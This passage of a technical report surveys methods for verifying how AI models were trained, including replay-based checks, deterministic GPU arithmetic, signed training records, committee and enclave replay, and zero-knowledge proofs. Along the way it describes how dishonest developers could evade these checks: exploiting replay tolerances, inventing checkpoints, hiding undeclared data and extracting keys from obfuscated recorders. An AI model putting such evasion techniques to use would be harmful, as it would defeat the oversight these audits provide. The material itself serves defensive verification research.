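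The argument requires more of H than collision resistance, because the prover must also be unable to find two datasets whose seeds give usefully related weights or orders. Choi and colleagues therefore model H as a random oracle and leave the search for a more realistic assumption to later work. By varying the number r, the prover can get about 4.3 billion seeds per dataset, but this helps little because even 20 items have more than 10¹⁸ possible orders. A more serious restriction is that the dataset must exist before training starts, so the method does not cover reinforcement learning, where the training data depends on what the model does during training.

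The other danger is a transcript with invented checkpoints. Replay would expose them, but it is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test and found one in a side effect of training. A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. For a data point d and weights W, they define

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out data) − (loss on d)

In an honest run, M is highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on d, and then falls. If the prover invented a checkpoint, or skipped part of the data it claims to have used, this temporary overfitting is missing or too weak. To check for it, the verifier only has to run the model on a sample of the data, without training anything.

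They tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens (word pieces), and on published checkpoints of the Pythia models. The effect was clearer in larger models, up to a billion parameters, but appeared weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is small. With 1 percent of the data, the new tests required 1.3 percent as much computation as the training. The tests detected a record that joined two different runs, a record with interpolated checkpoints, and omissions by the prover of as little as 5 percent of a segment's data.

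The test cannot find extra data that the prover never declared, because the verifier has no texts to try. Replaying the right segment reveals such additions, and an unusually large change in the weights may show which segment to replay. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of data in a few segments would go undetected, which matters most to a regulator worried about a small set of dangerous texts. *OVIG* reports a test of a similar attack, in which an attacker steered a model's training towards chosen wrong answers and succeeded on 86 percent of the targets. Adding a memorisation check did not lower that figure.

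### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round after every operation, so the order of the additions affects a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8 and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Real formats keep more digits but behave the same way. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) add 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic and round the sum to 16 bits. One order of addition gives 23.390625 and another gives 23.375.

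A GPU splits each large sum among thousands of threads. Different types of GPU have different numbers of compute units and different amounts of fast memory, so they split the sums differently. Varying memory delays can also change the order of the additions. Srivastava and colleagues got identical results when they repeated a run on the same type of GPU. When they used three different types, the weights diverged during training, even with the same random seed and software version and with settings meant to make training deterministic.

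A verifier that compares hashes will therefore reject some honest provers. It can instead compare the weights and accept small differences, as in *Proof-of-Learning*, but the tolerance must cover the largest difference that hardware produces between honest runs. A dishonest prover can exploit that tolerance, and Srivastava and colleagues cite several published attacks that spoofed such schemes.

A longer replayed interval leaves an attacker more room, because the small differences that arise even in honest replays accumulate. *OVIG* reports attacks on a simplified stand-in for *Proof-of-Learning* that compares weights by their overall distance. On the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B, no attack succeeded when the check covered one step at a time, but 31 percent succeeded with intervals of 400 steps and all succeeded with 2,000. On an image classifier, 60 percent succeeded even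 with single steps.

### Making the results match exactly

One remedy is to fix the order of additions. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) introduces a library called RepOps that does this for the common operations in neural networks. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum, so the GPU can still compute many entries at once, but it must add the terms within each entry in a fixed order. Any two chips that follow the same arithmetic standard then produce the same bits.

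The slowdown from RepOps depends heavily on the model and the chip. Training a Llama model with one billion parameters took 67 percent longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374 percent longer on the smaller T4. For DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, the figures were 312 and 258 percent. The slowdown is smaller for large matrices because they leave enough parallel work to keep the chip busy, which is encouraging for large models. However, RepOps worked only in 32-bit precision and on a single GPU, while large runs use lower precision and thousands of chips, which must also combine their results in a fixed order. The 67 percent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for a frontier run.

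Srivastava and colleagues let the order vary and remove its effects. The prover computes in 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which usually erases the differences. But sometimes the exact value lies so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU rounds up and another rounds down. The prover therefore logs "up", "down" or "ignore" for every intermediate value, and the verifier follows the log. This produced identical weights on all three GPU types, for both a 23-million-parameter image classifier and a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

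Training took the prover 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and replay took the verifier 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Storage is the bigger problem, because the compressed log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per 512-token step. At that rate, the 8.8-billion-token run of Choi and colleagues would need roughly 350 terabytes of logs. Nearly all of this storage is wasted, since the verifier needed only about 20 corrections per step, but nobody yet knows how to predict which corrections will be needed.

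A dishonest prover could also choose its rounding decisions to its advantage. Srivastava and colleagues argue, without proof, that this gives it little power, because it can only choose among models that differ in a few roundings and still has to use the declared data and settings. Arun and colleagues add that the method relies on rounding errors staying within the extra digits, which the hardware does not guarantee.

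### Letting a referee settle disputes

Once results match exactly, a verifier with little computing power can settle a disagreement about a very long computation. In Arun and colleagues' protocol, a client gives the same training job to two or more provers. If they return different models, a referee, who may be the client, finds the first point at which they disagree:

1. Each prover sends hashes of checkpoints spread over the run. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ.
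2. The provers rerun only the stretch before that checkpoint and send hashes of more closely spaced checkpoints. They repeat this until the dispute concerns a single step.
3. Each prover then sends a hash for every operation in that step. The referee finds the first one that differs and asks both provers to open it.
4. The referee checks that the operation belongs to the agreed model and that its inputs match earlier outputs. If only the outputs differ, the referee recomputes this one operation.

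With 20 checkpoints at each level, the provers rerun less than 6 percent of the training. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. It is certain to accept the correct result if at least one prover is honest, but it accepts a wrong one if all of them cheat.

This reduces the work only for the referee. An honest party still has to repeat the entire run and needs access to the developer's data. That may suit clients who rent cheap computing from strangers, the market that Gensyn, which employs most of the Verde team, wants to serve. It is harder to imagine rival AI companies or governments accepting this arrangement.

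### A signed record with a cheap sketch

*Training Witnesses*, published in September 2026, avoids both the second run and the mismatch between different GPUs by replaying steps on the prover's own hardware immediately after they happen. A program that runs alongside the training does the recording and replaying. The paper calls this program the prover, but this report calls it the recorder because it uses "prover" for the party that owns the machines. The recorder is meant to let researchers publish a certificate with a model so that others can check what went into the model, and the team has set up a public leaderboard for these certificates.

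For each training step, the recorder does the following:

1. It commits to the weights, the optimiser state and the data batch before the step.
2. It commits to the weights and optimiser state after the step.
3. It hashes these commitments together with the previous record and some secret material, and uses the result as a random number. If the number falls below a threshold, set in the tests to select 1 percent of steps, it replays the step.
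4. For a selected step, it reruns the agreed update program. It compares the sketch of the weights (explained below), the whole optimiser state and one randomly chosen part of the weights with what the training produced.
5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous record and the public key for the next signature.

Each secret key signs one record and then expires, and the recorder hashes it to derive the next key. Someone who steals the current key can sign later records but cannot rewrite earlier ones. The update program is a compiled file that the recorder exports from PyTorch or JAX, the two main software libraries for training. The recorder also measures the file's size, because a prover could otherwise hide training data inside the program.

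The verifier reads the certificate once, checks the signatures and the links between records, recomputes which steps should have been replayed, and checks that the finished model matches the record. It does this without repeating any training.

Committing to the weights at every step has to be fast. Arun and colleagues needed around 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimiser state of an 8-billion-parameter model on an Apple M3 chip, which is far too slow. The recorder therefore multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed matrix Q with fewer columns and hashes the product θQ, which is a much smaller sketch of the weights.

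### How the sketch differs from a hash

Unlike a cryptographic hash, the sketch is not collision-resistant. Q appears in the certificate, and anyone who knows Q can use ordinary linear algebra to find changes to θ that leave θQ the same. Hashing θQ does not help, since equal products have equal hashes.

A change that the sketch misses must still affect many weights. Take a row of three weights and let Q be the single column (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Changing one weight changes the row's product with Q, so a cheater has to change at least two to keep the product the same, for instance by adding 2 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second. In general, if Q has l columns drawn at random, then with probability 1 any l of its rows are linearly independent, so a change to one row of θ that the sketch misses must alter at least l + 1 weights. Checking a random weight is more likely to reveal a widespread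 change, which is why the recorder also compares a random part of the weights when it replays a step.

To commit to the optimiser state, the recorder computes sums with fresh secret coefficients in each of T rounds. Each round misses a difference with probability at most ½, so all T rounds miss it with probability at most 2⁻ᵀ, plus a negligible term. Because the coefficients are secret, the prover cannot search for a collision in advance.

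Each data batch gets an ordinary cryptographic hash, and every short window of tokens also gets a simpler one. A verifier can check whether a passage occurs in the recorded data by hashing it and looking up the result, and can therefore check claims such as "we did not train on the test questions". The same lookup can confirm a guess about the data, so the record, like an unsalted digest, does not hide guessable texts.

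Only the checkpoints that the prover wants to release get a full cryptographic hash of their weights. Substituting a different final model therefore requires finding a hash collision, while changes between training steps are checked only by the sketch and the replays.

### What the soundness theorem guarantees

The main theorem in *Training Witnesses* concerns a record with at least k false updates. Leaving out negligible terms, the probability that the verifier accepts it is at most

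(1 − p · g/N)ᵏ

where p is the share of steps that the recorder replays, N is the number of weights in the model, and g is the smallest number of weights that a change must alter to escape the sketch.

With realistic numbers, this guarantee is very weak. If p is 0.01, the model has two billion weights, and g is 1,000, which is a generous assumption, each false update lowers the bound by only five parts in a billion. Even after a million false updates, the verifier could still accept with probability 99.5 percent under the theorem.

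This is a worst case, in which the cheater changes as few weights as possible and fits every change to the sketch. The theorem protects poorly against such edits but well against ordinary cheating, such as training on the wrong data. If the prover trains on an undeclared batch with a common optimiser such as Adam, the optimiser state also changes. The recorder compares that state in full, so it detects the false step whenever it replays it, and a run with 300 false steps would escape detection about 5 percent of the time.

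The experiments are more reassuring about such edits. The team tried to change how a model with 100 million parameters behaved on chosen texts without altering the sketch or the rest of the model's behaviour. The sketch detected every attempt they plotted. They also inserted, removed and replaced training data, and the detection rates closely matched the theory. Detection was nearly certain at the amounts that earlier research found necessary to poison a model.

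Rounding causes a smaller gap between the theorem and the software. The proof for the sketch assumes exact arithmetic, but the experiments count a change as detected if the sketches differ by more than about one part in 100,000. To save memory, the recorder reconstructs the earlier weights by subtracting the update from the new ones, which does not always recover the original values because of rounding. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and subtracting 0.4 then gives 99.6.

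The team tested the system by training models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters and replaying 1 percent of the steps. Training the largest model, which was split across two GPUs, took at most 1.19 times as long as it would have without the system and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The recorder does much of its copying while the GPUs wait for data from each other. The overhead grew fairly smoothly with model size, but no one has tested the method on anything near the thousands of chips in a frontier run.

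### The program that holds the keys

*Training Witnesses* makes the standard cryptographic assumptions that nobody can find collisions in the hash function (BLAKE3 in practice) or forge signatures, and that each step has an independent chance of replay that the prover cannot predict. The verifier also has to count every attempt and treat an aborted run as a rejection. Otherwise, the prover could keep restarting until the steps chosen for replay happened to pass.

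The proof also assumes that the recorder ran correctly. In the theoretical version, a zkVM would prove this, but that would be slow, so the working version relies on obfuscation instead. The recorder's core is a scrambled program that contains its secret keys and runs on the prover's machine. The team calls it an engineering assumption that the prover cannot imitate this program, extract its code for use elsewhere, or modify it without invalidating the certificate.

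The 1.19 figure therefore applies to the version with the engineering assumption, while the theorem was proved for a version that nobody has shown to be practical. If a prover extracted the keys, it could predict which steps the recorder would replay, or sign an invented certificate. The verifier would see nothing wrong, because the signature would be valid and no hash would have been broken.

There is little evidence that the obfuscation holds. The team tested the software by giving it to an AI agent, Kimi K3, which failed to produce a false certificate in eight hours, but did not carry out a full professional security audit. Part of the recorder also runs in the same Python process as the prover's own code, and the team describes its protection against tampering there as "best-effort".

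The threat model is also narrower than a regulator's, because the prover has only "user-level control" over the training, whereas an AI company also controls the operating system, the drivers and the machines. The theorem does not cover information hidden in the initial weights either. The verifier receives those weights and has to judge them by inspection, although a seed like the one in Proof-of-Training-Data could help when training starts from scratch.

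This may be good enough for its intended use, because a researcher who wants a place on a leaderboard has limited reason to spend months attacking an obfuscated program. A company that faces a large fine, or a state that wants to evade a treaty, has much more reason to do so.

### Replay by a committee or an enclave

Two other protocols from 2026 take the replay out of the prover's control. *OVIG* gives it to a committee. AFTUNE, described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses an enclave, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Both protocols are designed for a customer who pays someone else to fine-tune a model.

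| | *Training Witnesses* | *OVIG* | AFTUNE, by Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the prover commits to | Sketches of the weights, and hashes of the optimiser state and data, at every step | Merkle roots of the final model and of the training state at the ends of long intervals | Hashes of the values that enter and leave each block of a few layers and steps |
| Who replays | A program on the prover's machine | A committee | An enclave on the prover's side |
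| Who or what selects the sample | The recorder, by hashing | A public random value, hashed with the commitments | The customer |
| Main trust beyond cryptography | The obfuscated program | An honest majority, and honest calibration of the tolerance | The enclave |

In *OVIG*, the prover posts its Merkle roots on a blockchain before a public random value determines which intervals the committee replays. The committee's GPUs may differ from the prover's, so the check has to allow some difference between their results. The committee computes the gradient (the direction in which the next update would move the weights) at its own endpoint and at the prover's, using the same data. It compares gradients rather than weights because limits on the size of updates can make a deviation look small in the weights while it remains visible in the gradient. It also checks the whole distribution of differences,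 since a single overall distance could hide a large change in a few places.

The tolerance is three times the variation measured between honest training runs on different GPUs. Even without this safety factor, the check wrongly rejected at most 0.43 percent of honest steps, and with it the check still caught every tested shortcut, such as dropping a tenth of each batch or secretly using lower precision. An attacker who knew the rule and stayed just within the tolerance changed none of the targeted answers, even with intervals of 2,000 steps. These results are far better than those of the weight comparison described earlier, but they are experimental. A new model, training method or chip may need a new tolerance, and whoever calibrates it has to be honest.

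*OVIG* puts the extra computation at 14.3 percent when a five-member committee replays 5 percent of the intervals. The test job was small, training about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. The protocol also relies on a deposit, which the prover loses if the committee catches it cheating. For this job, the deposit would be about $493. A deposit can make cheating unprofitable for a cloud company, but it is hard to set one for a state that values the model for military reasons.

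AFTUNE has to work within the small memory of an enclave, which cannot hold a large model. Jin and colleagues therefore divide the run into blocks, each covering a group of layers over a group of steps. The prover hashes the values at the boundaries of each block and sends the hashes to the customer. Neighbouring blocks share a boundary, so the output of one has to be the input of the next. The customer later chooses some blocks, and the enclave loads each one, checks the hashes, repeats the computation and checks that the results match within a tolerance.

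For Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, recording slowed training by 11 to 28 percent, depending on the block size. Larger blocks add less recording overhead but accumulate more rounding error, so they need a looser tolerance. Storage is again a burden, since even the setting with the least overhead used 179 gigabytes for 2,048 training examples, which would come to about 87 terabytes for a million. The slowdown figures exclude the enclave's replays, which took about two minutes per block in that setting, so they are not directly comparable with the 14.3 percent above.

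Jin and colleagues also point out that if the customer starts checking before training ends, the prover can watch when the enclave is busy and guess which kinds of blocks the customer prefers to check. They recommend that the customer wait until the prover has sent every commitment.

The choice of who replays also determines who sees the prover's secrets. Choi and colleagues assume a verifier whom the prover trusts with its data, code and weights. *OVIG* makes the training data public and offers no privacy during an audit. AFTUNE keeps the weights from the customer, but the customer supplied the training data, so the prover has less to hide than a company that trained on its own secret data. Such a company would have to let an enclave or a jointly trusted data centre do the replay, or use a zero-knowledge proof. With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier doesn't have to replay anything, but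 the prover has to do far more computation.

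## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover show that a training step followed the declared rule without revealing the weights or data. One of the most advanced systems takes minutes to prove a fine-tuning step that runs in about a second. It also proves a whole-number version of the step, which differs slightly from what the GPU computed. A design from June 2026 would avoid both problems by proving only small samples of the GPU's actual arithmetic, but nobody has built it.

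### What the proof guarantees

A prover has published commitments to the data batch and to the weights before and after a training step. It wants to prove that applying the update rule F to the old weights and the batch gives the new weights. The committed values and the random strings that open the commitments are the witness, the secret information that makes the statement true.

Soundness means that the verifier rejects if no witness exists. This guarantees almost nothing when a commitment is perfectly hiding, because the commitment is compatible with every possible value, so a witness exists for nearly any claim, even if nobody could compute it. Verifiers therefore need knowledge soundness, under which a prover can convince them only if it knows a witness. Cryptographers define "knows" using an extractor, an efficient algorithm that may run the prover's program many times, rewind it and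 give it different challenges. If the program convinces the verifier with more than negligible probability, the extractor must be able to obtain a witness from it.

Zero knowledge protects the prover. Call everything the verifier sees during the proof its view. The proof is zero-knowledge if an efficient simulator S, which receives only the public statement x, can produce an imitation that no efficient test D can tell from the real view:

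|Pr[D(view) = 1] − Pr[D(S(x)) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

If a verifier could have produced its view, meaning everything it sees during the proof, without the prover, then it learns nothing from that view except that the statement is true. A dishonest prover cannot use the same method to forge a proof, because the simulator that produces the view has an advantage that a real prover lacks, such as choosing the challenge before it commits.

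A zero-knowledge proof may still reveal a lot through the statement it proves. For example, a verifier that receives a model's proven loss on every page of a novel can tell whether the model has memorised the novel, even if the proofs reveal nothing else.

Many such proofs are also succinct, meaning short and quick to check. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that blockchain developers often use "ZK" for proofs that are succinct but not zero-knowledge. A developer with secret weights should therefore check that a system advertised as "ZK" hides them.

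### From a computation to equations

Most proof systems work in a finite field. The usual example is the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by p. With p = 97, 50 × 2 gives 3, −1 is the same as 96, and ½ is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98 leaves remainder 1. Real systems use much larger primes, such as ones near 2³¹ or 2²⁵⁵. This arithmetic never rounds, so the order of additions does not affect the result.

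Arithmetisation turns a computation into equations over such a field that hold only if the computation is correct. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual encoding for neural networks. The prover multiplies each number by a fixed scale, rounds it down and takes the remainder modulo p. With a scale of 100, 0.257 becomes 25 and −0.25 becomes p − 25. A multiplication then becomes the equation z = x · y. The equation b(b − 1) = 0 forces a value b to be either 0 or 1.

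Exponentials and similar functions have no short equations of this kind. For these, the system uses a public table of permitted input–output pairs, and the prover shows that each of its secret pairs is in the table.

Polynomials let the verifier check the equations with little computation. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so at a random point in a field of p elements they agree with probability at most d/p. A proof system can encode a table of millions of numbers as one polynomial, so the verifier can compare two tables by comparing the values of their polynomials at a single random point.

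### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Training consists mostly of multiplying matrices. Freivalds' check, which dates from the 1970s, tests a claimed product AB = C without repeating the multiplication. The verifier picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. With semicolons between rows, take

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50], r = (1, 2)

Then Br = (17, 23) and A(Br) = (63, 143). Cr is also (63, 143), so the verifier accepts. If the prover changes the 50 to 51, Cr becomes (63, 145) and the verifier rejects. But a prover that knew r in advance could change the second row of C to (45, 49) and still get 143, so the verifier must choose r after the prover has committed to C. If the verifier draws each entry of r uniformly at random from a field of p elements, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p.

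For n × n matrices, the check takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³. With n = 16,384, the width of Llama 3.1 405B's layers, it takes about 5,500 times fewer multiplications.

The check fails when the computer rounds. Suppose it keeps three significant digits, and take

A = [1 1; 1 0], B = [100 100; 0.4 0.4], r = (1, 1)

Both entries in the first row of the product are 100.4, which rounds to 100, so every entry of the correctly rounded C is 100 and Cr = (200, 200). But Br = (200, 0.8), and the first entry of A(Br) is 200.8, which rounds to 201, so the verifier rejects an honest result. It would accept a false C with 101 in the top left corner, because 101 + 100 = 201.

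Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues considered converting the GPU's numbers to exact integers first. The integers would be too long for the field the team uses, and splitting them up would make each operation take about 121 times as much work. The exact product would also differ from the GPU's rounded output, so the prover would have to prove every rounding separately. Training with 8-bit integers would avoid the problem, since sums of integers are exact, but the team knows of no frontier model trained entirely this way.

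### Sum-check

In Freivalds' check, the verifier works with the matrices directly. If they are secret, many systems use the sum-check protocol instead. It proves the sum of a polynomial's values over all inputs made of zeros and ones, which suits matrix products because each entry of a product is a sum. For example, the values of g(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy at the four such inputs add up to 9.

1. The prover sums over y and sends the result as a polynomial in X, which is g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 5X + 2. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 7, add up to 9.
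2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 4. The prover now has to show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 5 × 4 + 2 = 22.
3. The prover sends g(4, Y) = 14Y + 4. The verifier checks that 4 + 18 = 22 and picks a random value for y, say 3.
4. The verifier checks that g(4, 3) = 14 × 3 + 4 = 46.

Each round removes one variable, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A prover that claims a false total must send a false polynomial in the first round. This polynomial is a line that meets the true line at no more than one point, so unless the verifier picks that point, the next claim is also false. The final claim is therefore almost certainly false too, and the verifier needs only one value of g to check it. If g is secret, the prover opens that value from a commitment to g.

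### From logistic regression to language models

The first practical proofs of training covered tiny models. In 2023, Garg and colleagues proved that a logistic regression with about 1,000 parameters came from running a declared algorithm on a committed dataset. When Liang and colleagues reran Garg's code, the proof took ten minutes and the commitments took another hour. zkDL, from the same year, handled image networks with tens of millions of parameters. In 2024, Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters, and ZkAudit took five and a half minutes for one with 3.5 million.

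*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in 2026 as *VeriLoRA*, handles models with billions of parameters by proving a kind of training that needs less computation. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a model's original weights and trains a few small matrices alongside them. The system proves the model's output, the gradients and the update of the small matrices, which together make up the whole training step. For the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, the prover splits each input into five digits, looks up each digit's exponential in a separate table and multiplies the results.

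Proving a training step on one A100 GPU took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the values took a further 156 to 554 seconds. Verification took less than four seconds. These figures are for a batch with a single training example, which the 3-billion-parameter model processes in about 0.9 seconds without a proof. The proofs alone for 10,000 such steps on the 13-billion-parameter model would take one GPU 29 days.

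The proof also covers only the fixed-point version of the training step. A developer that trains in the usual floating-point formats gets slightly different weights, and the differences would grow over a long run, as they do between different types of GPU. The developer would therefore have to train in fixed-point arithmetic or prove facts about a near-copy of its model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this approximation acceptable for proving a model's answers, but not for proving which operations the GPUs performed.

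### Proving the result instead of the training

The October 2026 system by Liang and colleagues, described in its title as a "proof of training", proves how well the finished model performs on test texts but nothing about the training process. The verifier first chooses a measure, such as the loss, and an acceptable range. The prover then commits to the finished weights, and only after that does the verifier reveal the test texts. The prover shows that the committed model achieves the stated result on them. This takes one forward evaluation, so the amount of computation does not depend on the number of training steps.

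A regulator could use such a proof to check a developer's claims about test scores, or to look for signs that a model has memorised a particular text. The proof would not show how much compute the training used or what else was in the data, since very different runs can reach the same score. It also would not show that the committed model is the one the developer sells.

Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, with 512 tokens of text. Softmax took more than half of the time on the smaller models. These figures are sums of separate benchmarks on synthetic numbers, and the team did not time a complete proof for a real model. Other jobs on the same GPU could make the work up to 70 times slower. Committing to 13 billion parameters would take about another half hour, once per model.

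The paper defines only ordinary soundness, which guarantees little with the perfectly hiding commitments it uses. Its main theorem refers to "the checkpoint committed", which has a clear meaning only if the prover knows exactly one set of weights that opens the commitment.

### Checking samples of the GPU's arithmetic

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proves facts about the floating-point operations themselves, but only for a random sample of them, to keep the computation manageable.

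Before training, the prover hashes a description of the architecture. The description specifies one complete training step, including the layers and their dimensions, the number formats, the order of the data, and how the GPUs exchange results. The verifier sees the hash but not the description. During training, the prover publishes Merkle roots that cover six intermediate tables per layer, including the layer's input and output.

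The prover repeats a challenged step on its GPUs and passes the intermediate values to the proof system as unverified "hints". The verifier picks random entries from a committed table, such as the output of a matrix product. A zkVM then runs a public checking program that reads the secret specification. The program checks that the hints match the published roots, recomputes each chosen entry from the corresponding row and column, and compares the result with the committed value.

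The zkVM proves only that the checks succeeded and never executes the training step, so the GPUs' work adds nothing to the size of the proof. The same public program works for every model because everything specific to a model is in the specification. The verifier can still infer the model's number of layers and approximate size.

Most of the proof covers multiply-accumulates, in which the GPU multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The inputs are in BF16, a 16-bit format that stores a number as a sign, a whole number of up to 8 bits and a power of two. For example, 1.5 is 192 × 2⁻⁷ and 2.5 is 160 × 2⁻⁶. To check their product, the circuit verifies that 192 × 160 = 30,720 and that the exponents add up to −13. The product is 30,720 × 2⁻¹³ = 3.75.

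Adding the product to the 32-bit total is harder, because the circuit also has to check the rounding. In three-digit decimal arithmetic, the prover could show that 100.4 rounds to 100 by writing 1,004 = 100 × 10 + 4. The circuit would check this equation and confirm that the remainder 4 is less than 5. "Less than" has no meaning in a finite field, so such comparisons need extra equations or a table.

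The team estimates about 90 constraints (equations in the proof) per multiply-accumulate, with a range of 50 to 150. One entry of a product with 16,384 terms therefore takes about 1.5 million constraints. Proving every entry of a single such product in Llama 3.1 405B would take about 5 × 10¹³ constraints. Proving 4,605 random entries per product instead would almost certainly catch a deviation in 1 percent of the entries. The team estimates that this would take only 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints for all 126 layers, including the gradients.

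Other operations take less computation to prove. BF16 has only 65,536 possible values, so a table can list an activation function's output for every input. Attention, the part of the network that relates words to one another, is harder. Efficient GPU programs never write its intermediate scores to main memory, so the prover cannot commit to them. Checking a single output therefore requires redoing a long calculation, and the design samples only 500 outputs.

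The prover can also commit to a compute limit before training. Each step's proof adds that step's operations to a running total and checks that the total stays below the limit. A developer that secretly trained on twice the declared data would have to use undeclared batches in half of its steps. Checking seven steps at random would detect this with 99 percent probability, if the steps with undeclared batches are in the committed record. A network tap is meant to reveal steps missing from the record.

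### What the overhead estimates cover

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training. They attribute to Baker and colleagues an estimate that earlier methods cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself. By these estimates, verifying a $100 million training run would cost at most $10 million with the new design and about $50 trillion with earlier methods.

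Much of that difference comes from proving less. The team estimates that a mixed audit of a 100,000-step run would cost $326,000. The audit includes 10,000 checks of single operations and 610 checks of one or more layers, but only ten checks of a full step. A full-step check would cost about $14,000 and take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. Checking every step would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget, even though each check is based on a sample.

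Only part of the 2 to 10 percent overhead was measured. The largest part, 1.6 to 8.2 percent, is the slowdown from making the GPUs give repeatable results. The team measured it by training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, using one method of dividing the work. Frontier runs combine several methods, and one of the most common would need new software to avoid a larger slowdown. The overhead of hashing during training is an estimate, and so is the proving speed of a million constraints per second per GPU, which the team says may be optimistic. The compute figure for a full-step check also assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens. Large runs process millions of tokens per step, so proving how all their gradients were combined could take considerably more compute.

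The greatest uncertainty is in proving the gradient computation. No one has produced a zero-knowledge proof of this computation in a GPU's own floating-point arithmetic for a language model with even a million parameters. The team calls this its riskiest milestone and acknowledges that a fundamental obstacle would force a redesign. Its estimate of 36 months to a deployable proof of concept therefore depends on solving an open research problem.

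### Proofs that tolerate rounding

Another approach changes the proof system to accept small errors. In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues replace the verifier's exact comparisons with comparisons up to a tolerance δ, so the prover and verifier can use ordinary floating-point numbers.

This lets a cheating prover shrink its error. In the earlier example, suppose it claims a total of 10 instead of 9 and sends 5X + 2.5 instead of 5X + 2. The values at 0 and 1 are 2.5 and 7.5, which add up to 10, so the check passes. Whatever number the verifier picks next, the error is now ½ instead of 1. In a finite field, ½ is just another nonzero number, so the claim is as false as before. With real numbers, the prover can halve the error in every round until it falls below the tolerance. A sum of 16,384 terms takes 14 rounds, which shrink the error by a factor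 of 16,384.

Bitan and colleagues prove a limit on how fast any cheating strategy can shrink the error, so the verifier will probably reject if the initial error Δ is large enough compared with δ. The required ratio Δ/δ grows exponentially with the number of rounds and the degree of the polynomial, so long sums require precise arithmetic. Replacing the verifier's challenges with hashes also weakens this protocol more than it weakens ordinary sum-check, because a cheating prover can make gradual progress from round to round.

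In November, *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from single sums to whole circuits of additions and multiplications. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose result is within Δ₀ of the exact answer, and very probably rejects any result off by more than Δ. There is no guarantee for results between these two thresholds. The verifier's challenges are complex numbers on the unit circle, so multiplying by a challenge does not make an error larger.

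A training proof that tolerates small rounding differences could remove the need to reproduce every rounding step, and perhaps the need to make GPUs deterministic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect that such a shortcut would reduce the largest part of their proving work by a factor of 10 to 100. It would first require commitments that remain secure when the committed values are only approximate, and a tolerance that separates rounding from cheating. As in approximate replay, a dishonest prover could exploit a loose tolerance.

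Precision is another obstacle. In the protocol by Das and colleagues, the number of digits that suffices grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth. A training step passes through more than a hundred layers and back again, while BF16 keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. An ordinary GPU result would probably be too far from the exact answer for the verifier to accept, so the prover would have to recompute the step more precisely. The protocol is still theoretical, with no implementation or measured proving times.

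### What each family of proofs assumes

A proof system's security also depends on how it commits to polynomials. The systems by Liao and colleagues and Liang and colleagues use points on an elliptic curve. To commit to a number m, the prover picks a random number ρ and publishes

C = m · P + ρ · Q

where P and Q are public points. The random term hides m perfectly. Binding relies on the discrete logarithm assumption, here that nobody can find the number x for which Q = x · P. Anyone who knew x could open C to any value. The designer can derive P and Q by hashing public text, so that nobody knows x from the start. A large quantum computer could find it and so break binding, but the committed weights would stay hidden.

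Some proof systems, such as Groth16, use pairings, which are functions on elliptic curves that let a verifier test products of hidden values. These systems can produce proofs as short as a few hundred bytes, but many need a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters from a secret number and then destroys the number. Anyone who keeps a copy can forge proofs of false statements. Several parties can run the setup together, and it is safe if at least one of them destroys its share. Rival states could therefore run it together without having to trust each other.

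Proof systems based only on hashes need no such secret, and quantum computers are not known to break them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose this kind and expect proofs of about 200 kilobytes. To save computation, they use Poseidon, a hash function designed for finite fields. One call takes about 75 constraints, compared with 7,500 for SHA-256. Their proofs therefore depend on the security of Poseidon, which is much newer than SHA-256.

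| Commitments based on | Example | Added assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves without a setup secret | Liao and colleagues, Liang and colleagues | Discrete logarithms are hard to compute | The prover can open a commitment to other weights |
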